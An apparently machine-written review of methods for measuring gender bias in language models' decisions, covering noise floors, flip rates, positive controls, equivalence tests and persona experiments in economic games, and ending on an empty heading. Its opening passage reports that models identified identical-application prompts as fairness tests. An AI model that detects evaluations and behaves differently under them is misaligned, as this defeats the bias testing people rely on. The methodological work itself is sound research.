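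Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names associated with different races, and the models declared a tie every time. They also declared a tie every time the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. The ties therefore show that the models detected the identical text, but not how they would treat applicants who differ. When asked, the models usually identified both kinds of prompt as tests of fairness or bias.

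To avoid this, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single prompt looked like a test of bias, but comparisons across prompts were still fair.

### Why flip rates miss real effects

Suppose a model says yes to a man with probability $p$ and to a woman with probability $q$. Two runs of the man's prompt disagree if one gives yes and the other no, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the woman's prompt, the probability is $2q(1-q)$. The average noise floor is therefore

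$$\text{floor} = p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

One run of each prompt will disagree with probability

$$\text{flip rate} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\text{flip rate} - \text{floor} = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

So a gender effect adds only its square to the flip rate, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. If the model says yes to 50% of men and 60% of women, the floor is 50% for men and 48% for women, or 49% on average. The flip rate for the gender swap is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, so a gap of 10 percentage points raises the flip rate by one point. An experimenter who measured the floor only for men would find no excess.

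Using flip rates also requires far more runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 50% from one of 49%, an experimenter would need about 39,000 gender-swapped pairs and as many pairs of reruns. Comparing how often each gender gets a given answer requires only about 390 runs per gender to detect a difference between 60% and 50%.

The effect also shows up in the direction of the flips. Of 1,000 gender-swapped pairs, about 500 will get different answers. The model will say yes only to the woman in about 300 of these and only to the man in about 200. If gender had no effect, the split would be close to 250–250, and a split at least as uneven as 300–200 would occur about once in 100,000 experiments. McNemar's test is the standard way to check such a split.

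Yang and colleagues found a real gender effect that barely showed in the flip rate. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its answer. In a borderline case, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

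Tests of direction miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated experiments with 300 cases. When the change of condition raised the probability of a "yes" answer by 10 points in every case, McNemar's test detected the effect 94% of the time. When it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, compared with 3% when there was no effect. Finding such effects requires running each case many times under both genders.

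### Could the test have found bias?

An experiment may find no gender effect because there is none or because it could not have detected one. A positive control, which is a change that should alter the answers, helps to tell these apart. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The answer flipped in 87% of cases with one model and 96% with the other, far above the noise floor. Adding a year to the patient's age instead changed almost none of the answers.

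*Minimal But Conditional*, a résumé audit from July 2026, first confirmed that its three models responded to real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, the prompt more casual and the hiring criteria vaguer, with references to "culture fit". The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models seemed to prefer candidates who looked more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) similarly tests models both on résumés with a clear right answer and on equally qualified ones that differ only in demographic details.

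These controls show that a model reads the material and that its answers can change, but not that the experiment would detect a gender effect much smaller than a difference in qualifications. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases of known size to their medical rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, with a margin of error in the second case that included zero. The largest ranking bias in the earlier study they were checking was 0.067 places, so this control doesn't show that the experiment could detect a bias that small.

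Sometimes a task cannot reveal bias because the model can copy its answer from the prompt. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), models rated patients' pain from descriptions that included the patient's own rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so they would have treated women and men identically whatever their biases. The researchers removed the patients' ratings before the main experiment.

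### What counts as one observation?

A hundred runs of one prompt say a lot about that prompt and very little about others. If the gender gap varies from one scenario to the next, more runs of the same scenario cannot show what happens elsewhere. Suppose the true gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and an experimenter runs $k$ scenarios $n$ times for each gender. If the model says yes about half the time, the standard error of the average gap is

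$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{0.5}{kn}}$$

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. In this table, $\tau$ is set to 10 percentage points, and every row uses 1,000 runs for each gender.

| Scenarios | Runs of each scenario per gender | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Treating all the runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points in every row. With a single scenario, that would make the result look more than four times as precise as it is. The invented dictator game in the first section, with 1,000 runs for each gender, has the same limitation, because its margin of error of 4 points applies only to that wording of the game.

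One remedy is to resample by scenario, which means drawing scenarios at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each one together, and recalculating the result. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of results, which is used as the margin of error. With this method, Bellibatlu and colleagues put the floor of their main model between 5.6% and 11.7%. Treating their 4,320 comparisons as independent would have given a narrower range, about 7.8% to 9.5%. An earlier attempt with only four cases produced a floor of 13.6%.

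A mixed-effects model does a similar job within a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{female} + u_{\text{scenario}} + v_{\text{name}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's rating, "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $\beta$ is the gender gap. The terms $u$ and $v$ let ratings differ across scenarios and names. In this form, the gap is the same in every scenario. If it may vary, the regression needs another term that gives each scenario its own gap.

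The names in an experiment are also a sample, so a result can depend on which ones the researchers chose. In the pain study, Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients from every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews had used two names for White men. On a ten-point scale, the other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the study had used only Greg Baker, it would have seemed to show a consistent bias against White men.

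The test also needs to use the same scenarios for both groups. Vohra and Ravikiran first found that new wording in the prompt seemed to bias the models against applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but in that part of the experiment the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

### Many comparisons, and claims of no effect

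A researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. When there are hundreds of tests, researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the findings they report.

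The pain study shows why this matters, and it is a good model for reporting work on gender. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, with patients of four races and both sexes. They made 1,386 comparisons between White men and the other groups on the same cases. Only 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate. Six remained significant after the Holm correction within a single configuration, all favouring Black patients. Pain ratings showed no consistent direction of difference between women and men.

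They also reported the noise floor alongside the flip rates, and found that the two have to be measured in the same way. In one model, the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed in 16.0% of reruns, which used different random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random draws). It changed in 18.9% of comparisons between patients when those also used different seeds. When both patients had the same seed, the decision changed in only 8.6% of comparisons, which made the flip rate look well below the noise floor.

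In the study's larger set of 50 cases, the flip rate typically exceeded the floor by half a percentage point. By the square law, even this small excess is consistent with shifts of about 7 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision, so claiming there was no meaningful effect required other evidence.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. If an experiment could reliably detect only gender gaps of 15 points or more, finding no gap does not rule out a gap of 10 points.

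An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin around zero and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. For the pain ratings, every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale. In the set of 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

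The evidence on opioids was weaker. The first part of the study had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With 50 cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 points, but only 170 were within 5. Some of these results are weak evidence of equal treatment, because about half of the configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time and could hardly offer one more often to anyone else.

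The choice of margin also depends on the human benchmark. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. With a margin of 10 points, a test can rule out an 11-point gap like this one, but not a gap half that size.

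## Do models decide differently when told they are a woman or a man?

In some experiments models do decide differently when told they are a woman or a man, but the gap is usually small and its direction depends on the model. The gap is much larger when researchers ask a model to describe a person's attitude to risk than when they ask it to take risks as that person.

### Choosing between lotteries

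Holt and Laury's lottery list is a useful test because the human gap in it is well established. The chance of the higher prize rises over its ten choices, and at the fifth the riskier lottery's average payoff overtakes the safer one's:

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth choice | 0.4 × \$2.00 + 0.6 × \$1.60 = \$1.76 | 0.4 × \$3.85 + 0.6 × \$0.10 = \$1.60 |
| Fifth choice | 0.5 × \$2.00 + 0.5 × \$1.60 = \$1.80 | 0.5 × \$3.85 + 0.5 × \$0.10 = \$1.975 |

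A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore switches at the fifth choice. A player who values each extra dollar less than the last switches later. For example, a player who values money by its square root, so that \$4 is worth only twice as much as \$1, makes six safe choices before switching.

*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave this list to ten models from five companies, 35 times with each of two prompts. One was "In all subsequent answers, you are a man. A male human." The other was "In all subsequent answers, you are a woman. A female human." The model had to reply with the number of the first row in which it would pick the riskier lottery.

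DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite were more cautious when told they were women than when told they were men, which matches the human pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not respond to gender. Grok-3 may have been more cautious when told it was a man, and the two Llama 3.1 models gave mixed results.

The GPT models mostly switched at the fifth row of the list and justified this with the average payoffs. A model that treats the list as a calculation has little reason to answer differently when told it is a woman. Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to be highly cautious or to love risk, which changed most models' choices substantially. The exceptions were DeepSeek Chat, which took more risks when told to avoid them, and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely changed its choices and gave 138 unusable answers in 450 requests. These instructions serve as a positive control. They show that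 the GPT models' choices can change with instructions, so the lack of a gender effect in those models is more informative than it would be in Llama 3.1 8B.

The evidence for the gender effects is weaker, because Mazyaki and colleagues report no significance tests or margins of error for them. Among people, women make only about 0.3 more safe choices than men, and the effect size of 0.17 implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 in people's totals. If a model's answers varied as much, 35 runs for each gender would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 1.3 choices, four times the human one. A smaller gap could be detected in a model with steadier answers. Even if gender had no effect, random variation would make some models look more cautious when told they are women and others when told they are men.

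The study also did not compare the gender swap with a placebo change. Two of its other prompts, which told the model that it lived in the USA or in Europe, could have served as a rough placebo. The task may also have weakened the persona by asking the model to simulate a process in which "the AI chooses" between the lotteries.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found that some models decide much more consistently than others. They repeatedly gave six newer models identical problems in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Among runs in which a model had judged the risk to be similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, while Grok 4 did so only 80% of the time overall and 66% in triage. Grok 4 is a different model from Grok-3, but its inconsistency is a reason to want more than 35 runs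 before believing that Grok-3 reverses the human pattern.

Another difficulty is that models never receive the money. According to *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025), Holt and Laury found that multiplying the prizes by 20 to 90 made people much more cautious when the prizes were real, but had little effect when they were hypothetical. So the fairest benchmark for a model might be people who also play for hypothetical money.

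### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma 7B, a small Google model, play both roles with sums from 2 to 10, allowing only whole-number offers. The model played with no persona, as Joseph, or as Kelly, and they ran each configuration 100 times.

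They summarised its choices with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which describes how much a player dislikes inequality. If player $i$ receives $x_i$ and the other player receives $x_j$, the outcome is worth

$$U_i = \begin{cases} x_i - \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } x_i < x_j \\ x_i - \beta\,(x_i - x_j) & \text{if } x_i \ge x_j \end{cases}$$

to player $i$. Here $\alpha$ measures the dislike of having less than the other player and $\beta$ the dislike of having more.

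Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer offers $s$, which is less than 5. Accepting is worth $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$ to the responder, and refusing is worth 0. If $s$ is the lowest offer the responder will accept, the two are equal, so

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{10 - 2s}$$

A responder who accepts 3 but nothing lower has an $\alpha$ of 0.75, within the range of 0.6 to 1.0 that Corazzini and colleagues give for people. A responder whose minimum is 1 has an $\alpha$ of 0.125.

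Without a persona, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, and the researchers estimated its $\alpha$ at 0.454. This may be too high. A responder who didn't care about inequality would also accept 1, the smallest positive offer, so a minimum of 1 shows only that $\alpha$ is no higher than 0.125 when the sum is 10. When the sum is 3, the same minimum gives an $\alpha$ of 1, because 1 is a third of the money. An estimate that combines different sums therefore depends heavily on which sums the experimenter chose.

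For a proposer, an offer of $s$ is worth $(10 - s) - \beta(10 - 2s)$ if the responder accepts. Each additional unit offered changes this by $2\beta - 1$, so the proposer does best with an equal split if $\beta$ is above 0.5, and with the lowest offer the responder will accept if $\beta$ is below 0.5. Gemma offered nearly half, and its estimated $\beta$ was 0.542, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that Gemma, unlike most people, gives more weight to not having too much than to not having too little. But a selfish proposer who fears refusal might also offer half. The dictator game would be a better test, because the other player cannot refuse.

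Gender made little difference to these results. Average offers were between 46% and 48% of the sum for every combination of male and female proposers and responders. The average minimum that Gemma would accept was 1.52 as a man and 1.46 as a woman. For a sum of 10, these minimums correspond to an $\alpha$ of 0.22 and 0.21. Female proposers also had a slightly higher $\beta$. Both differences fit a stereotype of women as more accommodating. Corazzini and colleagues call the stereotype effects "modest but significant", but they give no significance test. The experiment also used only one name for each gender, Joseph and Kelly, so it can't separate the effect of gender from that of anything else that distinguishes the two names.

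Having a persona seems to have mattered more than which name it had. Gemma's minimum was close to 1 without a persona and about 1.5 with either name, a change several times as large as the difference between the two names.

### Weighing gains and losses

Corazzini and colleagues used a different model, Qwen 2.5 32B, for choices between gambles and sure payments. They fitted its choices to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses. In this theory, an amount $x$ has the value

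$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have a new meaning. They are exponents that describe how the value of gains and losses changes as the amounts grow. An exponent below 1 means that each extra unit matters less than the last. Loss aversion is measured by $\lambda$. When the two exponents are equal, a $\lambda$ of 2 means that a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this makes little difference in the example below.

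Suppose a coin toss either wins an amount $G$ or loses 100. A player is indifferent to the bet when

$$G^{\alpha} = \lambda \cdot 100^{\beta}$$

The last column of this table applies that equation to the published estimates.

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Win needed to accept an even chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human estimates | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 251 |
| Qwen, no persona | 1.062 | 0.932 | 1.542 | 86 |
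| Qwen as Joseph | 1.091 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 10 |
| Qwen as Kelly | 1.091 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 10 |

The identical estimates for Joseph and Kelly are convincing evidence that gender had no effect only for gains. The estimates for gains show no suspicious pattern, and the formula accounts for 87% of the variation in Qwen's choices under both names. For losses, the three estimates are exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700 (the last describes how Qwen weighs the probability of a loss). Fitting rarely produces three round numbers, so the procedure may have stopped at a limit or a preset value. If it did, it could return the same estimates for Joseph and Kelly even if Qwen chose differently under the two names.

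These estimates also imply something hard to believe, that with either name Qwen would accept a coin toss that could win little more than 10 or lose 100. The formula accounts for only 61% of the variation in this part of the data, so it would be more reliable to compare directly how often Qwen accepted each gamble as Joseph and as Kelly.

Qwen's estimated loss aversion fell from 1.54 without a persona to 0.80 as either Kelly or Joseph. The fitting problem might explain this drop too, but it resembles the change in Gemma's minimum offer. It also shows why experimenters should compare a female persona with a male one. Someone who compared Kelly only with the no-persona prompt would have concluded that being a woman made Qwen much less averse to losses, although being Joseph had the same effect.

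### Describing an investor and choosing as one

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, biographies of 200 women and 200 men. For each biography, the models first labelled the person a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. Then they took on the person's identity and divided \$10 between a fund of US shares and a government bond. Finally, they chose between gambles and sure payments, which gave estimates of the parameters of prospect theory.

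| | Llama: women | Llama: men | OLMo: women | OLMo: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-averse | 94.5% | 24.5% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
| Put into shares, out of \$10 | \$5.11 | \$6.33 | \$6.50 | \$7.13 |
| Loss aversion ($\lambda$) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Liu and colleagues note that the labels agree with research in which women are more averse to risk. The direction agrees, but the size does not. If caution follows a bell curve of the same width among women and among men, and everyone above some level of caution counts as risk-averse, then Llama's labels imply an effect size of

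$$d = \Phi^{-1}(0.945) - \Phi^{-1}(0.245) \approx 2.3$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. OLMo's labels also give 2.3. The largest gap between women and men in Filippin's comparison of four risk tasks was 0.55.

Part of this exaggeration may come from the method. The researchers turned off random sampling, so each model always gave its most likely label. A model that gave "risk-averse" only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives for every woman would have labelled them all risk-averse. The biographies, which another model wrote, also differed in much more than gender. One described Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer interested in day trading. If that model gave such interests to men more often, the labels could partly reflect the interests. Swapping the name and pronouns within each biography would separate the effect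 of gender from the effect of interests.

The gender gap in the models' investments was much closer to the human one, though the same caveat about the biographies applies. As men, the models put between 6% and 12% more of the money into shares than as women, and the gap reached 15% for OLMo when the prompt gave the returns from past recessions. In the investment game, a similar task, men usually stake 10–15% more of the starting sum than women.

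The researchers found no significant gender differences in the third task. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the models' choices hardly depended on the biographies. Age, for example, made no significant difference either, although Llama had earlier put \$4.31 into shares when playing people in their fifties and \$6.51 when playing people in their twenties. Liu and colleagues describe many of the answers as unreasonable and suggest that the models could not handle the task.

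Liu and colleagues then trained the models to make decisions that fit each biography better. For each biography, they trained the model to favour a statement that matched the person's risk label over one that did not. They report that this improved the models' estimates for losses. But the labels came from the first task, in which a model had called nearly all the women risk-averse. Training on such labels could introduce an exaggerated stereotype into decisions that had shown little or no gender gap.

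### Is gender different from any other persona?

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models played the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game, a public goods game and the box-opening bomb task. The usual instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", which became "You are a helpful male assistant" or "You are a helpful female assistant" for the gender personas. Each model made each decision 100 times under each instruction.

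Giving a model a persona based on gender, age, education or ethnicity significantly changed its average decision in 26.3% of comparisons with the usual instruction. Occupational personas did so in 48.3%, and asking the model to pick from 21 listed amounts, instead of naming any amount, did so in 55%. Researchers who use one answer format for a model and another for human subjects could therefore easily mistake an effect of format for a difference between models and people.

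The 26.3% combines gender with the other three attributes and compares each persona with no persona, so it does not measure gender bias. Even if a model gave significantly more money than it did with no persona when told it was a woman, but not when told it was a man, the two personas might not differ significantly from each other. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zebang Deng and others suggesting that male and female personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction, as seems to have happened with Gemma and Qwen.

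Some of the models gave the same answer so consistently that a small gender effect would have been invisible. With the usual instruction, GPT-4o gave away exactly half the money in all 100 dictator games. People give about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025). DeepSeek V3 always opened 50 of the 100 boxes in the bomb task, which is the choice with the highest average payoff. Opening $k$ boxes avoids the bomb with probability $(100-k)/100$, so the average payoff is

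$$\frac{k(100-k)}{100}$$

which peaks at \$25 when $k$ is 50. A gender cue might make the model slightly less likely to choose 50 without changing a single answer in 100 runs. In this task, a model without a gender gap would match people, since Filippin found no gap between women and men either.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether personas affected how consistent, and in this sense rational, the models' choices were. They gave each model 25 budgets to divide between two accounts, or between itself and another player, and scored how well the choices fitted a single set of preferences. Neither the male nor the female persona changed this score significantly in any model, even where personas changed the model's preferences.

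### Strategy, trust and negotiation

A female persona did change another measure of skill. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, had models play games in which the best move depends on what the other player does. They used each model's choices to estimate how many steps of reasoning about the opponent it had done. A level 0 player chooses at random, a level 1 player responds to an opponent it expects to choose at random, and higher-level players expect opponents to be at various lower levels. They ran each game 30 times and found the average level that best explained the choices.

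This average rose in GPT-4o, InternLM V2 and Claude 3 Opus when they played as women instead of men. If anything, this contradicts the old stereotype that men are more rational. Jia and colleagues suggest that the training text links demographic descriptions to patterns of behaviour, but they did not test this explanation or provide separate human scores for women and men.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tested 38 personas, but their main chart shows only statistically significant results, which tend to overstate the true effects. Scores also vary widely between games. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 0.14 in one cooperation game and 3.59 in a game about interpreting signals. Changing a few of the 30 choices might alter the estimate considerably.

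Much of the work on trust concerns the partner's gender. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to a partner described as a woman than to one described as a man. When the model itself is assigned a gender, the human difference it would have to reproduce is small. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which men sent slightly more money than women and the two were equally trustworthy.

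*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) has a design that would suit a test in which only the persona's gender changes. A model with a persona moves first in a trust game, so its decision cannot depend on anything the partner has done. The study also compares the model's predictions of how a persona will behave with its decisions as that persona. Making the same comparison for women and men would test whether the contrast between Liu and colleagues' first two tasks also appears outside investing.

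In negotiation experiments, a persona can have a large effect when it describes behaviour directly. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), where models bargained over a price, sellers with a competitive persona won 65% of their negotiations, compared with 15% for sellers with an altruistic one. Telling a model that it is a woman gives it much less information about how to behave. If that instruction moved a seller a tenth of the way from competitive to altruistic, its win rate would fall by 5 percentage points, and an experimenter would need about 1,600 negotiations for each gender to detect the change reliably. The study had about 250 for each persona.

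There seems to be no comparable test of willingness to compete. An experimenter could adapt Niederle and Vesterlund's design by offering a model the same choice of payment schemes in several tasks, once when told it is a woman and once when told it is a man.

### Results by task and model

| Task | Models | As a woman rather than a man | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery list | DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | More cautious | 35 per prompt |
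| Lottery list | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | No clear change | 35 per prompt |
| Lottery list | Grok-3 | Possibly less cautious | 35 per prompt |
| Lottery list | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Mixed | 35 per prompt |
| Ultimatum game | Gemma 7B | Accepted slightly lower offers | 100 per configuration |
| Gambles with gains | Qwen 2.5 32B | No clear change | 100 per configuration |
| Gambles with losses | Qwen 2.5 32B | Unclear because of a possible fitting problem | 100 per configuration |
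| Labelling investors | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | 70 and 74 points more likely to be "risk-averse" | None (sampling off) |
| Shares or bonds | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Put 6–15% less of the money into shares | None (sampling off) |
| Strategy games | GPT-4o, InternLM V2, Claude 3 Opus | Reasoned more steps ahead | 30 per game |

None of these experiments compared the gender swap with a harmless rewording or a placebo change, so none fully measured how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to gender. Wang and colleagues came closest by varying the answer format, which had more effect than demographic personas did. *Benevolent Dictators?* used neutral variations of the prompt to check how robust models' choices in the dictator game are. Adding a gender swap to each variation would show whether a gender gap persists when the wording changes.

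The gaps in the table are large only for the investor labels. The fairest comparison for that task is the choice between shares and bonds, because the same models used the same biographies in both. It suggests that a model can exaggerate women's caution when it labels investors and still show gender gaps roughly as large as people's when it invests. People show a milder version of this mismatch in games about generosity, where they expect larger gender differences than usually exist.

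One explanation is that models rely less on stereotypes when they calculate. The GPT-5 models fit this explanation, since they worked out the average payoffs in the lottery list and ignored gender. DeepSeek Reasoner fits it less well, because it was one of the two models that became more cautious when told they were a woman, even though it was built to reason at length before answering and the GPT-5 models ran with minimal reasoning.

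## Can a persona prompt stand in for women or men as a group?

Some researchers use persona prompts in place of human subjects, a practice known as silicon sampling. However, running the prompt "You are a woman" 1,000 times collects 1,000 answers from one model rather than one answer from each of 1,000 women. Simulated samples often get the direction of a difference between groups right, but they tend to exaggerate how much people's answers depend on their group, and they miss much of the variety within each group.

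### The case for simulated samples

The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues helped start the practice in 2023. They gave GPT-3 backstories based on the demographic details of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), the team reported that the patterns of correlation in GPT-3's answers to political questions mirrored those in people's answers.

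Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who rationally pursues their own interests. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose a counterpart, *Homo silicus*, a language model that researchers can supply with money, information and preferences and then observe. They argue that a language model's training makes it an implicit model of people. Their simulations of several well-known experiments gave results qualitatively similar to the originals.

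Recent evidence supports a modest form of this claim. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Opus 5.5, both given a few examples, and 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The simulator may have benefited from being trained on data from the same families of surveys as the test questions.

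*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* tested eight models by having them answer questions about economic preferences in the role of about 70,000 real people from 74 countries. The models reproduced many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability, but did poorly on differences between countries. The study concludes that they are not reliable substitutes for representative surveys.

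In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by giving the most common answer every time. If 70% of people prefer story A, two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks A will agree with 70% of people.

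### Agents built from interviews

A model might do better if it knew more about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each person from different amounts of information, without seeing their answers to the test questions.

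| Information used for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Simulations based on demographic details were barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Adding interviews made them much more accurate on attitudes but no more accurate on the games, which included the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Economists use these games to measure gender differences, so the best simulations of individuals have no advantage on the decisions most relevant to this subject.

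The survey simulations were about equally accurate for women and men, with a gap of at most 0.8 percentage points. This doesn't show that they reproduced the real gender difference in answers, because a model that gave every person the same answer could also be equally accurate for both while showing no gender difference.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had more discouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by giving a model a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the twins and the same people 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On an accuracy scale where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748 and personas with only demographic details scored 0.746. The twins' answers correlated slightly better with the people's answers than the demographic personas' did (0.20 against 0.15).

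These results may differ from Park and colleagues' partly because of the questions asked. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey items and useful clues to about four in ten, while many of the twins' tasks were less closely related to the information the model had about the person.

Interview-based agents solve one problem with the prompt "You are a woman", which doesn't specify how women differ from one another. Five hundred agents built from interviews with 500 women start with the real variety in those women's ages, jobs and opinions. But researchers have to recruit and interview the women first, so the method saves money mainly when they have many further questions for the same people.

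### How the persona is written

There are many ways to tell a model that it is a woman, and they don't give the same results. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine of them, by combining three ways to assign the role with three ways to signal gender and ethnicity:

| Assigning the role | Signalling the group |
|---|---|
| Direct: "You are a Hispanic woman" | A title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia" |
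| Third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman" | A plain description, such as "a Hispanic woman" |
| Interview: the persona has already answered questions about its identity | A labelled category, such as "a person of gender 'female'" |

These prompts covered 15 groups, each combining one of five ethnicities with one of three genders (women, men and nonbinary people). Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for all 15 groups, and answered 100 opinion questions for the eight groups with human survey data.

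The researchers looked for stereotypes by counting the words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. The most frequent of these words included "blonde", "slender" and "yoga" for White women, and "outdoor", "beer" and "honesty" for White men. Nonbinary personas had the most of these words and the least variety in meaning, while male personas were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also had more of these words and less variety than other ethnic groups.

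Interview-style prompts and names reduced the number of stereotyped words in all five models. In one case, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English when given a plain third-person description of a Hispanic person, but none when given the same description as an interview.

The effect on survey answers was much smaller. In OLMo 2 7B, the model that best matched people, the average distance from human answers was 0.12 with an interview and an explicit description, and 0.14 with most other prompts. Random answers scored 0.25. Using names didn't change how closely the answers matched people's, even though it had made the self-descriptions less stereotyped. "Ms. Garcia" may be a weaker cue than "a Hispanic woman". Within each ethnic group, the average distance for women and men differed by at most 0.01.

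Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, matched people's survey answers worse than random answers did. Llama was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option, as if nearly everyone in the group agreed.

A researcher who tries nine prompts and reports only the one closest to the human data will make the simulation look more accurate than it is. The researcher also needs to test the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it.

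### An outsider's picture

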